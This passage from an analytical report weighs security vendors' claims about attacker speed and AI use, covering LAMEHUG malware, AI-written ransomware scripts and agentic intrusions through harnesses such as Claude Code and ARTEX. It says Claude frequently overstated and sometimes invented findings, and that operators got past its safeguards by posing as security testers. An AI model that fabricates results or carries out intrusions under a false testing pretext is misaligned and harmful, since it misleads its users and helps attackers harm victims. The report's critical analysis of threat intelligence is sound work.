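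| 2:11 | The attacker opens Privnote, a website for notes that delete themselves |
| 2:24 | The attacker downloads WinSCP, a file transfer program |
| 2:44 | The attacker runs WinSCP, and a firewall blocks the connection |
| 2:54 | The attacker opens Google Drive |
| 3:16 | The attacker starts going through files and folders, and continues until 39:56 |
| 4:03 | The attacker starts trying to move data to Google Drive, and continues until 1:25:45 |

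The employee gave the attacker access willingly, after CHATTY SPIDER's usual kind of persuasion by phone, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw or steal a password. Both programs and both websites have ordinary uses. The attacker switched to Google Drive ten seconds after the firewall blocked WinSCP. Google Drive was harder to block than WinSCP because a business that uses it can't easily cut off access.

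OverWatch detected the activity before the theft was complete. CrowdStrike doesn't say when, or whether any files had already been stolen. The attempts to move data lasted more than 80 minutes, so the loss could have been anywhere from minor to serious.

In its press release, CrowdStrike reduced all this to one sentence, writing that "data exfiltration began within four minutes of initial access" without mentioning the firewall or the detection. A reader would conclude that the criminals had stolen the data. CrowdStrike was more careful in an infographic about the report, writing that the group took four minutes to "attempt to exfiltrate" data. The four-minute figure is also approximate, since the first attempt came at 2:44 and the second at 4:03.

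The case supports the company's broader point about speed. A firm that watched only for lateral movement would have seen nothing, and one that took 29 minutes to respond would have given the attacker 25 minutes with Google Drive. The press release describes the case in a paragraph on breakout time, directly after the words "As AI accelerated attacks", but it is not an example of breakout, and CrowdStrike reports no use of AI in it.

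### Mandiant's clocks

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, also publishes timing data, but it measures different things. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarizes findings from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. One of Mandiant's measures fell much further than breakout time, and another rose:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
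| Breakout time (CrowdStrike, eCrime) | An attacker gains a foothold | The attacker moves to another machine | Average 29 minutes, down from 48 in 2024 |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | One group gains access | A second group takes over | Median 22 seconds, down from over 8 hours in 2022 |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | An intruder gets in | Somebody detects the intrusion | Median 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 |

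The drop in hand-off time mostly reflects a change in how criminals divide the work. In the past, one group would often break in and then sell the access on an underground market. Mandiant says more of these groups now work directly with the gang that will use the access. According to Kutscher, they install that gang's preferred malware during the first infection, so there is hardly any wait. The hand-off time has fallen steadily since 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

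Mandiant's dwell time rose in 2025 because more of the intruders it investigated stayed hidden for months. Spies and North Korean remote workers stay hidden for as long as they can, and the median for each of those two categories was 122 days. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average leaves out both because it covers only eCrime, so the rise in dwell time doesn't contradict the finding that some criminals got faster that year.

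Faster hand-offs could explain some of the fall in breakout time. CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether its clock starts when the first group gets in or when the second takes over. If it starts with the first group, breakout time includes the wait for a buyer, which disappears when the groups cooperate.

CrowdStrike's data can't have included many such waits. The average was 84 minutes in 2022, so at most about one timed intrusion in six could have included a wait of eight hours. But a few long delays can raise an average considerably. Removing an eight-hour wait from one intrusion in twenty would lower the average by 24 minutes, over two-fifths of the fall between 2022 and 2025.

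### Did AI make breakouts faster?

"As AI accelerated attacks, the average eCrime breakout time fell to 29 minutes", CrowdStrike wrote in the press release. This suggests, but doesn't state, that AI caused the drop. it-daily's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a news article on the report, called attackers' growing use of AI the primary driver of the change. On the page of the report that introduces the 29-minute figure, CrowdStrike says that adversaries are getting significantly faster but doesn't give a reason.

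AI can't explain the early part of the decline. The eCrime average had already fallen from more than nine hours in 2018 to 84 minutes by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A change of method may exaggerate that fall, but CrowdStrike had other explanations for it at the time. Param Singh, then vice president of OverWatch, told SearchSecurity in 2021 that gangs had moved from individuals to large organizations, and that they could buy ready-made tools from ransomware developers instead of building their own.

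In 2023 Meyers told SiliconANGLE that a typical attack a year earlier had used booby-trapped Word documents and a standard hacking toolkit. Since then, he said, attackers had turned to stealing logins, often by tricking people, and to using tools already on the network. This shortens the breakout time, because an attacker who arrives with the password of an employee with broad access can skip much of the searching and stealing that used to count toward it.

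Voice phishing grew quickly just before the largest drop in the series. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a 442% rise between the first and second halves of 2024. Mandiant saw the same shift in its own investigations, where voice phishing accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025 and was the second most common way in, according to Kutscher. CyberScoop's article on the 29-minute figure attributes the attackers' lead to refined techniques and to social engineering that got them into high-privilege systems faster. It mentions AI only later, in a prediction by Meyers about zero-days.

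AI may still have contributed to the 40% drop in 2025. Attackers can use it to write scripts, make sense of an unfamiliar network or prepare a phone call, and any of these could save minutes. But CrowdStrike's chart of four AI-using groups is weak evidence that it did. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and FANCY BEAR are state groups, so the eCrime average excludes them. RENAISSANCE SPIDER used AI to translate its lures, before the measured time begins. PUNK SPIDER used AI-generated scripts to take passwords from backup systems, shut down databases and destroy evidence, which ransomware gangs usually do after moving beyond the first machine.

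A more direct test would compare the breakout times of criminal groups that use AI with those of groups that don't. The report doesn't make this comparison, although CrowdStrike published separate averages for five categories of attackers in 2019 and promised more detail in future. If the groups using AI were faster, the reason could still be skill instead of AI, but if they were no faster, it would be hard to argue that AI was the main cause.

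Mandiant is more cautious about AI's role. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to speed up their work, but that the company doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches were the direct result of AI. In Mandiant's experience, most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. That judgment is about why break-ins succeed, so how much time AI saves attackers once they are inside remains an open question.

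CrowdStrike's press release for its August 2026 hunting report gives no new average breakout time, but it does report that intrusions using phone deception doubled in the first half of the year. In one incident it describes, a criminal group called SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes. The theft was fast, as at the law firm, and the release doesn't mention AI in describing it.

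## Case reports of attackers using AI as an aid

CrowdStrike's AI chapter includes case reports, short accounts of what one group did on one or a few occasions. They show what AI did in particular attacks, which the 89% rise and the 29-minute average don't. A case report can establish that something happened and how it worked, but not how common the practice is, because analysts write up only the attacks they noticed, and they prefer unusual ones.

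A case report also can't show what would have happened without AI. A group that used a chatbot to translate its phishing page for another country might otherwise have hired a translator, used an older translation program or not targeted that country.

### How analysts recognize AI use

Attackers' own files sometimes show that they used AI. FANCY BEAR's malware contains the requests it sends to a language model, and RENAISSANCE SPIDER put up a web page with a chatbot's reply still in it. Companies that run AI models can also read what attackers type. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and this disclosure helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

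CrowdStrike can't read those conversations, so like other security companies, it often has to judge by style. According to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), the FunkSec ransomware gang's scripts had detailed comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. In *GREYVIBE* (2026), Hassan Nejad examined fake security-check pages that a Russia-linked group had aimed at Ukrainians. He judged with moderate to high confidence, based on markers in the code, that a language model had generated the pages.

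Code style is weaker evidence of AI use than a leftover chatbot reply. Many programmers now use AI assistants, so a criminal who copies a script from the internet may be running AI-written code without having used a model. An attacker can also delete the comments, which are the best stylistic clue.

In its AI chapter, CrowdStrike marks its less certain judgments with "likely" but doesn't define the word as a probability. US intelligence agencies use it to mean a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If CrowdStrike means something similar, a few of its "likely" cases are probably wrong. For example, it writes that FRANTIC TIGER, BLIND SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER likely used AI to help make malware or the files that deliver it. If each judgment independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 34%.

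CrowdStrike has also dropped some of its hedges without giving new evidence. Its *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025), published that August, says RENAISSANCE SPIDER "likely" used AI for a translation, while the February 2026 report says the group "has used" it. The February report also says PUNK SPIDER "likely" used AI-generated scripts to destroy evidence, but the press release, as carried in Digital IT News' *CrowdStrike 2026 Global Threat Report Released* (2026), omits "likely".

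### LAMEHUG, malware that gets its commands from a model

LAMEHUG is the best documented of the four main cases, because several organizations analyzed the malware themselves. Ukraine's computer emergency response team made it public on July 17, 2025, in CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). A fuller English account came from the state agency that runs the team, in SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). (APT28 is another name for FANCY BEAR.)

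The attackers emailed Ukrainian government bodies from a compromised account, posing as a ministry representative. They attached an archive whose name suggested a PDF but which contained malware. Other copies of the malware were disguised as AI image generators. In one sample that the software company Splunk examined, the program generated images for the user while the malicious part ran in the background.

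Once the victim opens the file, LAMEHUG sends a request to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reaches the model through Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and lets programs use them over the internet. The request describes a task in plain English. The model returns Windows commands to carry it out, and LAMEHUG runs them without checking them.

One request is for commands that collect details of the computer and its network. Another is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the folders where people usually keep them. The malware then sends everything to a server the attackers control.

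Before LAMEHUG, a programmer would have written the commands into the malware. The commands do simple tasks that a Russian military hacking group presumably didn't need help with, so the model saved very little work. Stealth is the more plausible benefit, because antivirus software often recognizes malware by known code in the file, and this file doesn't contain the commands that do the stealing.

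IBM's security researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, wrote that AI-generated commands let attackers adapt their tactics during a break-in without new malware. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that hackers can interact with the malware through prompts, much as they would with a chatbot.

LAMEHUG doesn't appear to work that way, though it would be a real change if it did. The requests are fixed text inside the program, according to the Ukrainian alert as quoted in The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025). CrowdStrike says the attackers also used deterministic settings, which make a model give the same answer to the same request as far as possible. To make the malware do something else, the attackers would have had to change the program, as with ordinary malware.

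Relying on a model also has drawbacks for the attacker. LAMEHUG is useless if it can't reach Hugging Face or if its access tokens stop working, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the tokens were probably stolen. The model could return a command that fails, and the malware wouldn't detect the failure. The requests also give antivirus software something new to look for.

CrowdStrike did not find the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware. It regards the campaign as an experiment because the prompts were simple and the malware couldn't survive a restart, which suggested short-lived access.

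Other organizations stressed LAMEHUG's novelty. Google described it as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalog of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack workflow. LAMEHUG could be new in both ways without working any better than older tools.

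Google found that FANCY BEAR kept developing the tool, which fits less easily with a limited test. Newer samples were better disguised and contacted the attackers' server in a different way, so the group apparently thought the tool was worth improving. It is still unclear how well it worked against real targets. The Hacker News noted in July 2025 that nobody knew how successful the AI part had been, and neither CrowdStrike nor Google says how many victims there were or how many documents were stolen.

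SSSCIP linked the attacks to APT28 with moderate confidence, while CrowdStrike and Google attribute them to the group without qualification.

The choice of an open model may matter more in future than it did with LAMEHUG, whose creators still accessed the model through Hugging Face. Attackers who run an open model on their own server don't depend on a provider that can cut them off. When Google found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, Google could disable the accounts and other assets behind it. Google's Billy Leonard told Axios that his team was closely watching attackers' use of open models.

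### PUNK SPIDER's scripts

PUNK SPIDER's AI-generated scripts, short programs that each carry out a series of commands, had two main purposes.

The first was to steal passwords from Veeam Backup & Replication, a program that companies use to back up their computers. The program needs accounts on the machines it copies, and it stores the login details in a database. An intruder who controls the backup server can often extract them and use them to reach the rest of the network. According to CrowdStrike, Gemini wrote these scripts.

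The second was to prepare for encryption and destroy forensic evidence. Database programs keep their files open, which can stop ransomware from encrypting them, so gangs shut the programs down first. DeepSeek likely wrote these scripts.

Gangs used these techniques before they had AI, and many still use them without it. In August 2025, CrowdStrike listed stealing passwords from Veeam among the year's most common ransomware techniques. It named PUNK SPIDER as one of the groups stealing passwords this way but didn't mention AI there.

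The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* (2025) describes intruders who reached a backup server and tried to read its stored passwords with a single command in an ordinary database tool. They later deployed Akira, the ransomware that PUNK SPIDER uses. A script from a chatbot would have saved them only a search for that command, or perhaps some trial and error if the victim had an unfamiliar version of the software.

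CrowdStrike writes that such scripts do not fundamentally alter how attackers operate, but that they "can significantly improve capabilities that support essential operations". It also considers it highly likely that moderately resourced attackers such as PUNK SPIDER benefit most from AI. That makes sense, since a gang like this knows what it wants a script to do but may not have a good programmer available when it needs one.

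But CrowdStrike doesn't compare intrusions with and without the scripts, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It also doesn't say how many of PUNK SPIDER's 198 intrusions involved AI, or explain how it identified the models. It is harder to tell whether Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a piece of code than to tell that some model did, unless the attackers leave behind a chat log, a browser history or a comment that names the model.

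In its August 2026 hunting report, CrowdStrike described other criminals' scripts and password-stealing tools as "likely written by LLMs" (quoted in Cyber Daily, 2026).

### FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's job applicants

FAMOUS CHOLLIMA began taking remote jobs under false identities before today's chatbots existed. US government agencies publicly warned employers about such North Korean workers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. The workers then relied on forged documents, borrowed identities and their own programming skills.

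In August 2025, CrowdStrike described how the group had since added AI to every stage. It drew on its own investigations and on reports by Google and OpenAI about how people misused their models. The evidence is better for some stages than for others:

| Stage | Use of AI | Evidence | CrowdStrike's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Altering photos for false identities | Email addresses of known aliases in a leaked user database from an AI photo editor | "Plausibly" |
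| Application | Writing résumés and cover letters | Google's and OpenAI's reports | Credited to those companies |
| Interview | Changing faces on live video | Web searches, a downloaded face-swapping app and a payment for its premium version | "Very likely" |
| Interview | Preparing answers and doing coding tests | OpenAI's report | Credited to OpenAI |
| Job | Writing and translating emails, answering messages | Incidents that CrowdStrike investigated | Stated as fact |

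The photo evidence is the weakest, because an email address in the user database shows only that somebody signed up for the service. Yet in February 2026, CrowdStrike wrote without qualification that the group had used AI image manipulation services to create fake personas. The company may have learned more by then, but it doesn't say so.

Face-swapping could change the interview stage the most. Someone who fails an interview normally can't come back the next week for the same job, but an operative with a new face and name can. CrowdStrike found that operatives had face-swapping tools, but it doesn't describe catching anyone using them in an interview, and the AI chapter of its February report doesn't mention live face-swapping.

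Once hired, the operatives use AI much as their colleagues do. They ask coding assistants for help and have their emails translated. CrowdStrike's chart describes this as using AI "to evade detection and maintain employment", which presumably means doing the job well enough that the employer doesn't become suspicious. (One tool that CrowdStrike lists as an AI coding assistant, VSCodium, is a free code editor to which users can add AI features.)

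AI matters more to these workers than to most employees. According to CrowdStrike, they aren't fluent in English and likely hold three or four jobs at once, so they need AI to finish the work and keep up with messages from several employers. Before AI tools, an operative with poor English had to write slowly, rely on a better speaker or use cruder translation software. AI could also let people with weaker English or programming skills take part.

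CrowdStrike also credits AI with enabling the group to sustain its pace of more than 320 incidents in the year to June 2025. The evidence for this is indirect, because North Korea could have reached the same count by assigning more people to the scheme rather than by having each worker hold more jobs. CrowdStrike acknowledges that some details of how the group uses the technology "remain speculative".

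### RENAISSANCE SPIDER's translated lures

RENAISSANCE SPIDER uses a trick called ClickFix. A web page shows a fake check that the visitor is human, with instructions that get the visitor to run a malicious command on their own computer. The command installs software that lets the attackers control the computer remotely. Because the victim has to follow several steps, the instructions must be in a language they read easily.

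The attackers used AI to translate a lure page into Ukrainian. CrowdStrike compared a lure from October 2024 with one from March 2025 and found them apparently identical except for the translation. The later page still contained the chatbot's English introduction to the translation, so somebody had evidently copied the whole reply without reading it.

This is solid evidence that the group used a language model, but poor evidence for CrowdStrike's claim in the February report that AI translation made the lures more credible. A security check that opens with a chatbot talking about a translation should make a careful visitor suspicious. The Ukrainian may have been better than an older translation program's, but CrowdStrike doesn't compare them.

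The two lures are the closest thing in the AI chapter to a fair before-and-after comparison, because little about the page changed apart from the translation. If CrowdStrike knew how many visitors followed the instructions on each, it could estimate how much the translation helped. It hasn't published those numbers and may not have them, since the attackers owned the web server that would record visits.

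### FunkLocker, RALord and propaganda

Check Point suspected that the FunkSec gang used AI to help write its ransomware, FunkLocker, because the code comments were fluent. The gang appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. But Check Point found that some of the data the gang published came from older leaks by political activists, so the real number may have been much lower.

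The program was also clumsily written. Check Point found that it needlessly repeated work, calling the function that encrypts a folder and its subfolders five times where a typical program would call it once. Pasca (2025), in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, found that the program encrypted files only if it had first downloaded a wallpaper image. Either flaw could have come from an inexperienced programmer, an AI model, or an inexperienced programmer who accepted whatever the model produced.

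CrowdStrike has a more specific reason to suspect AI. It found that FunkLocker and a second ransomware program, RALord, share encryption flaws "specific to templates generated by the unrestricted AI model WormGPT", a model tuned for cybercrime. The inference depends on the match with WormGPT's output, because a shared flaw alone could mean that one criminal copied from the other. The report doesn't describe the flaws, so outsiders can't check that match.

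An encryption flaw sometimes lets victims recover their files without paying. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether this one does, but criminals who can't judge a model's code may be selling or using a defective product. The Russia-linked group that Hassan Nejad studied also used flawed malware, which it had probably written with AI help. The design flaws let researchers watch part of the group's operations for an extended period.

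Propagandists use AI mostly to produce more material. According to CrowdStrike, a pro-Russian propagandist used it during 2024 and 2025 to make videos and realistic news websites for campaigns aimed at elections in the United States and Germany. Filling a news site with articles used to take a staff or a lot of copying, but one person can now do it with an AI model. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many people visited the sites or believed them.

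Google Threat Intelligence Group found propagandists using Gemini for research, translation and writing, but it had not found the resulting articles in circulation. It saw no evidence that they had successfully automated their work, and no breakthrough in their capabilities.

### What forum users talk about

CrowdStrike also counted mentions of AI models on internet forums in 2025. People mentioned ChatGPT 550% more than any other model. The other commonly discussed models were Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. WormGPT was the only model built for crime in the top ten, and people discussed it far less than the big commercial models.

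Some of the forum users weren't criminals, so the data can't show that criminals mostly use ChatGPT or have little interest in specialized tools. CrowdStrike attributes ChatGPT's lead mainly to its general popularity. Users also compare other models with ChatGPT, and some call any language model "ChatGPT", so a post can add to ChatGPT's count even if the writer uses another model.

The monthly changes had little to do with crime either. Mentions rose mainly when a company released a new version, when users complained about a model's performance or when a service went down. The largest increase for Grok came after it produced racist and antisemitic content. A ransomware gang that uses a model every day but never posts about it adds no mentions.

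The cases in the same chapter don't match the ranking. FANCY BEAR built its malware around Qwen, which wasn't among the five most discussed models, and PUNK SPIDER apparently used Gemini and DeepSeek. CrowdStrike connects WormGPT, which had few mentions, with two ransomware programs. These few cases can't establish which models criminals prefer, but they show that rarely mentioned models can turn up in real attacks.

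Advertisements on criminal forums are a little more informative, because they show what sellers expect criminals to pay for. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the market for illicit AI tools had matured in 2025, with subscription tiers and ad-supported free versions. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as an aid to phishing.

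## Case reports of AI agents carrying out intrusions

In an agentic intrusion, an AI agent operates inside a victim's systems with little human direction. It runs a command, reads the output, uses it to choose the next command, and continues until it reaches its goal or gets stuck. By contrast, when PUNK SPIDER used an AI model to write a script for getting passwords from a backup server, people still had to run the script, look at the result and decide what to do next.

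By this standard, FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG malware isn't an agent, because it never sends the results of its commands back to the model.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on a computer. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) calls this software a harness and says it connects the model to external resources. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for the next step. Claude Code, a harness for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a computer, which is useful for testing software and also for breaking into a network. More elaborate harnesses divide the work among several agents, keep notes and stop at certain points for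 a person's approval.

In its February 2026 report, CrowdStrike wrote that some attackers had run operations through Claude Code with little oversight, but that attackers had evidently not adopted such methods at scale. By August, CrowdStrike was describing AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations" in the title of the press release for its hunting report. That phrase also covers translation and script-writing, so it doesn't show how common agents had become.

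### Anthropic's espionage case

By February 2026, the public already had one detailed account of an agentic campaign, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

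The operators chose the targets. Their harness split each attack into small tasks for separate Claude agents, which mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model through MCP servers.

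People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to exploitation and choosing which data to take. In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic (2025) put this at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The full report gives two examples of how the work was divided:

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
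| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain what it counted. That figure is probably not based on hours alone, because the operator's share of the time in the two examples is only about 3% to 5%, comparing low estimates with low and high with high.

The word "tactical" also limits the estimate, because it presumably excludes building the harness and choosing whom to attack. The web summary omits the word and attributes 80% to 90% of "the campaign" to AI. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not any work the operators did by hand elsewhere, so the operators may have contributed more than the estimate suggests.

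Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how long the checking took.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* collected reactions from three academics. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial and was more worried that the AI had largely coordinated them.

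Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and described the operation as "a hybrid model", with AI doing the technical steps while people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic described it in similar terms, so the disagreement is partly about how much independence the word "autonomous" implies. Mitrokotsa also argued that existing attack frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, which is a harder objection to answer.

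Anthropic's report argues against this by citing the operation's pace as proof that the model worked autonomously. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. But that pace only rules out a person working by hand, since an ordinary network scanner is just as fast. Anthropic's web summary also overstated the pace at first, giving it as "thousands of requests per second". The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second.

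Anthropic didn't publish its record of what the operators asked Claude to do and how Claude responded to each result, which would be better evidence. Its report also names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own data. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. A government accused of spying would probably say that whether or not it was true, but outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's account.

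Other organizations have still repeated Anthropic's 80–90% figure. MITRE lists the campaign in its catalog of attacks but calls the group "likely China nexus", whereas Anthropic had expressed high confidence in state sponsorship. *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, a CrowdStrike article arguing for AI-powered defense, quotes the passage containing the figure. Neither source independently confirms the figure, which comes from Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

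### Four groups that left their servers open

On October 21, 2026, CrowdStrike published a report on four attacker groups that had used agents between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays WIRED's coverage of the report. All four groups had left the servers running their AI tools open to anyone on the web, so CrowdStrike's researchers could see which models they used and what they did with them. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with models from DeepSeek.

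| Group's language | Harness | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Elaborate | At least 15 organizations, in a campaign against Argentine health care |
| Chinese | Elaborate | Government bodies in Brazil and Colombia |
| Indonesian | Simple | Several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private organizations |
| Russian | Simple | Multiple targets, not described further |

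The Spanish- and English-speaking group had one agent, the "Supervisor", direct the steps of an attack and another, the "Executor", carry them out. CrowdStrike found evidence that the group had stolen passwords and medical records from at least one victim. The Chinese-speaking group used Claude Code to scout its targets, then let it attack on its own once a person had chosen a course of action. This group also targeted private organizations in Brazil and the United States, in fields from biotech to travel.

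The medical records are the only sensitive personal data that WIRED reports the groups taking. For most victims, its account shows that the attackers got in but not what they did afterwards. For example, a group that "compromised" a government domain might have copied years of correspondence or only defaced a disused web page.

Adam Meyers told WIRED that humans were still visibly involved in the attacks. People did some of the initial probing, then had the agents do the hacking at scale. The attacks used no new exploits and relied on common security failings that the victims could have prevented. Anthropic described a similar division of labor between people and agents, but two of these groups used basic, publicly available harnesses.

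### Is cost the main barrier?

Because the two groups succeeded with simple harnesses, CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on an AI-run campaign is its "token budget", not the difficulty of the engineering, Geller reported. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and model providers usually charge for each one.

Agents use many tokens because a model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the harness has to resend the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth step sends 100,000, and a run of 1,000 steps sends about 500 million in total. Harnesses shorten the history and providers often charge less for repeated text, but the bill can still be large. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one October intrusion by a Chinese group had taken in about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $7,000 at $5 per million tokens, or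 $420 at 30 cents. A spy agency would pay either amount to get into a foreign ministry, but a criminal who attacks hundreds of small businesses might not.

The four groups seemed to care about cost. They almost always used older models instead of the newest ones, and Meyers noted that legitimate users do the same to save money.

Still, CrowdStrike's conclusion goes further than the evidence in the coverage. The two simple harnesses show that an attacker doesn't need sophisticated engineering to break into badly protected organizations, but not that a lack of money kept these groups from attacking more. Evidence for that would be groups stopping when their budgets ran out, or groups with more money breaking into more organizations. Attackers who run models on stolen accounts don't pay for the tokens.

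Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of CrowdStrike, described another 2026 case, in which the agent's limitations held back the attack. A Chinese-speaking hacker tried to run an autonomous campaign with DeepSeek. The agent found targets and listed their weaknesses, but its attempts to exploit them stalled at first, according to Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*. The hacker eventually went back to working by hand, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A larger token budget might have allowed more attempts, but a more capable agent or better harness might have helped more.

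### VAULT PANDA and REVENANT SPIDER

Meyers gave two more examples in the September interview in which he counted 26 agentic adversaries. The more specific one involves VAULT PANDA, a Chinese group. Nicole reported him saying that the group used an agent to run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, and that CrowdStrike's analysts were "watching it learn in real time".

That is about one command every three seconds for almost an hour. A person could paste in prepared commands that quickly, but couldn't read each result and write a suitable next command. An ordinary script could also run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, so Meyers's remark about learning is the more important evidence of an agent. He presumably meant that the commands changed in response to what earlier ones had found, though the article gives no examples.

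Meyers contrasted the 29-minute average breakout time with this case, which he described as an entire intrusion "conducted in minutes from start to finish". The intrusion took 58 minutes, twice the average breakout time, but a whole intrusion involves much more than the first move to another machine. The article doesn't identify the victim, the model or what the agent obtained. The number of commands isn't a good measure of progress, because an agent may try fifty commands where an expert would need five.

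Fewer details are available about REVENANT SPIDER, a criminal group. Meyers said the group "was using an agent in the intrusion" and that agents "are now part of ransomware operations". These remarks leave open whether the agent ran the whole attack or only searched a few machines for passwords.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes another case, in which a financially motivated attacker used several agents working together to steal passwords. The speed is impressive, but the attacker may not have broken into thousands of systems, since a single database can hold that many credentials.

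### The ARTEX campaigns

In October, CrowdStrike published two reports on attacks that used ARTEX, a harness that runs several agents. Its developers first released it as open-source software for penetration testing (testing an organization's security by trying to break in), then made it proprietary after attackers used it. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign against financial institutions in which attackers stole data.

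The second, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), concerns a Chinese group (not to be confused with VAULT PANDA). The 1.4 billion tokens come from this campaign. VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them and had tried passwords or scanned for credentials at at least twelve others. The nine make up less than 5% of the targets, although the researchers may have missed some break-ins. The victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East.

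VAPOR PANDA's server intermittently exposed the agents' transcripts, so CrowdStrike could see where people had stepped in. At certain points, people sent the agents messages in Chinese labeled "human instruction". Between these messages, the agents pursued several lines of attack at once and switched when one failed. In the intrusion at a Greek government body, an operator gave an agent a file from 2022 containing keys to the mail system. The keys had probably never been changed, and the agent used them to read people's mail.

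The operators also told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. This is useful evidence that attackers avoid the product, but the finding also serves CrowdStrike's commercial interests.

CrowdStrike called the campaign an escalation in Chinese groups' use of agents, "from single intrusions to multiple simultaneous engagements". But Anthropic had already described a Chinese group attacking several targets at once in September 2025. If both accounts are right, the newer campaign was larger but not the first to run attacks in parallel.

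In another ARTEX case, the victim was the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers look for security flaws and warn those affected. It was attacked in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, which relayed BleepingComputer's reporting, the institute said the attacker went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, using two previously unknown flaws. This is an exception to Meyers's observation that the four groups in the October 21 report used nothing new. The attack produced more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. The scripts are the better sign of an agent, because a simple scanner can send any number of requests but doesn't write new programs as it goes.

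The institute attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. This may mean only that nobody intervened once the attack had begun, and a person may still have chosen the target. In at least one case, when OpenAI's own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, no criminal was behind the agent. *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reported Kurtz's view that the damage stayed limited because the agents had a limited goal, not because security tools stopped them.

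### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Investigators have several kinds of evidence to work with, and some of it is easy to overread:

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A command every few seconds for an hour | Software is issuing the commands | Whether the software is an agent or a script |
| Emojis, good documentation and careful error handling in a tool | A model wrote the tool | Who or what ran it |
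| Commands that adapt to unexpected results | A person or an agent is reading the output | Which of the two |
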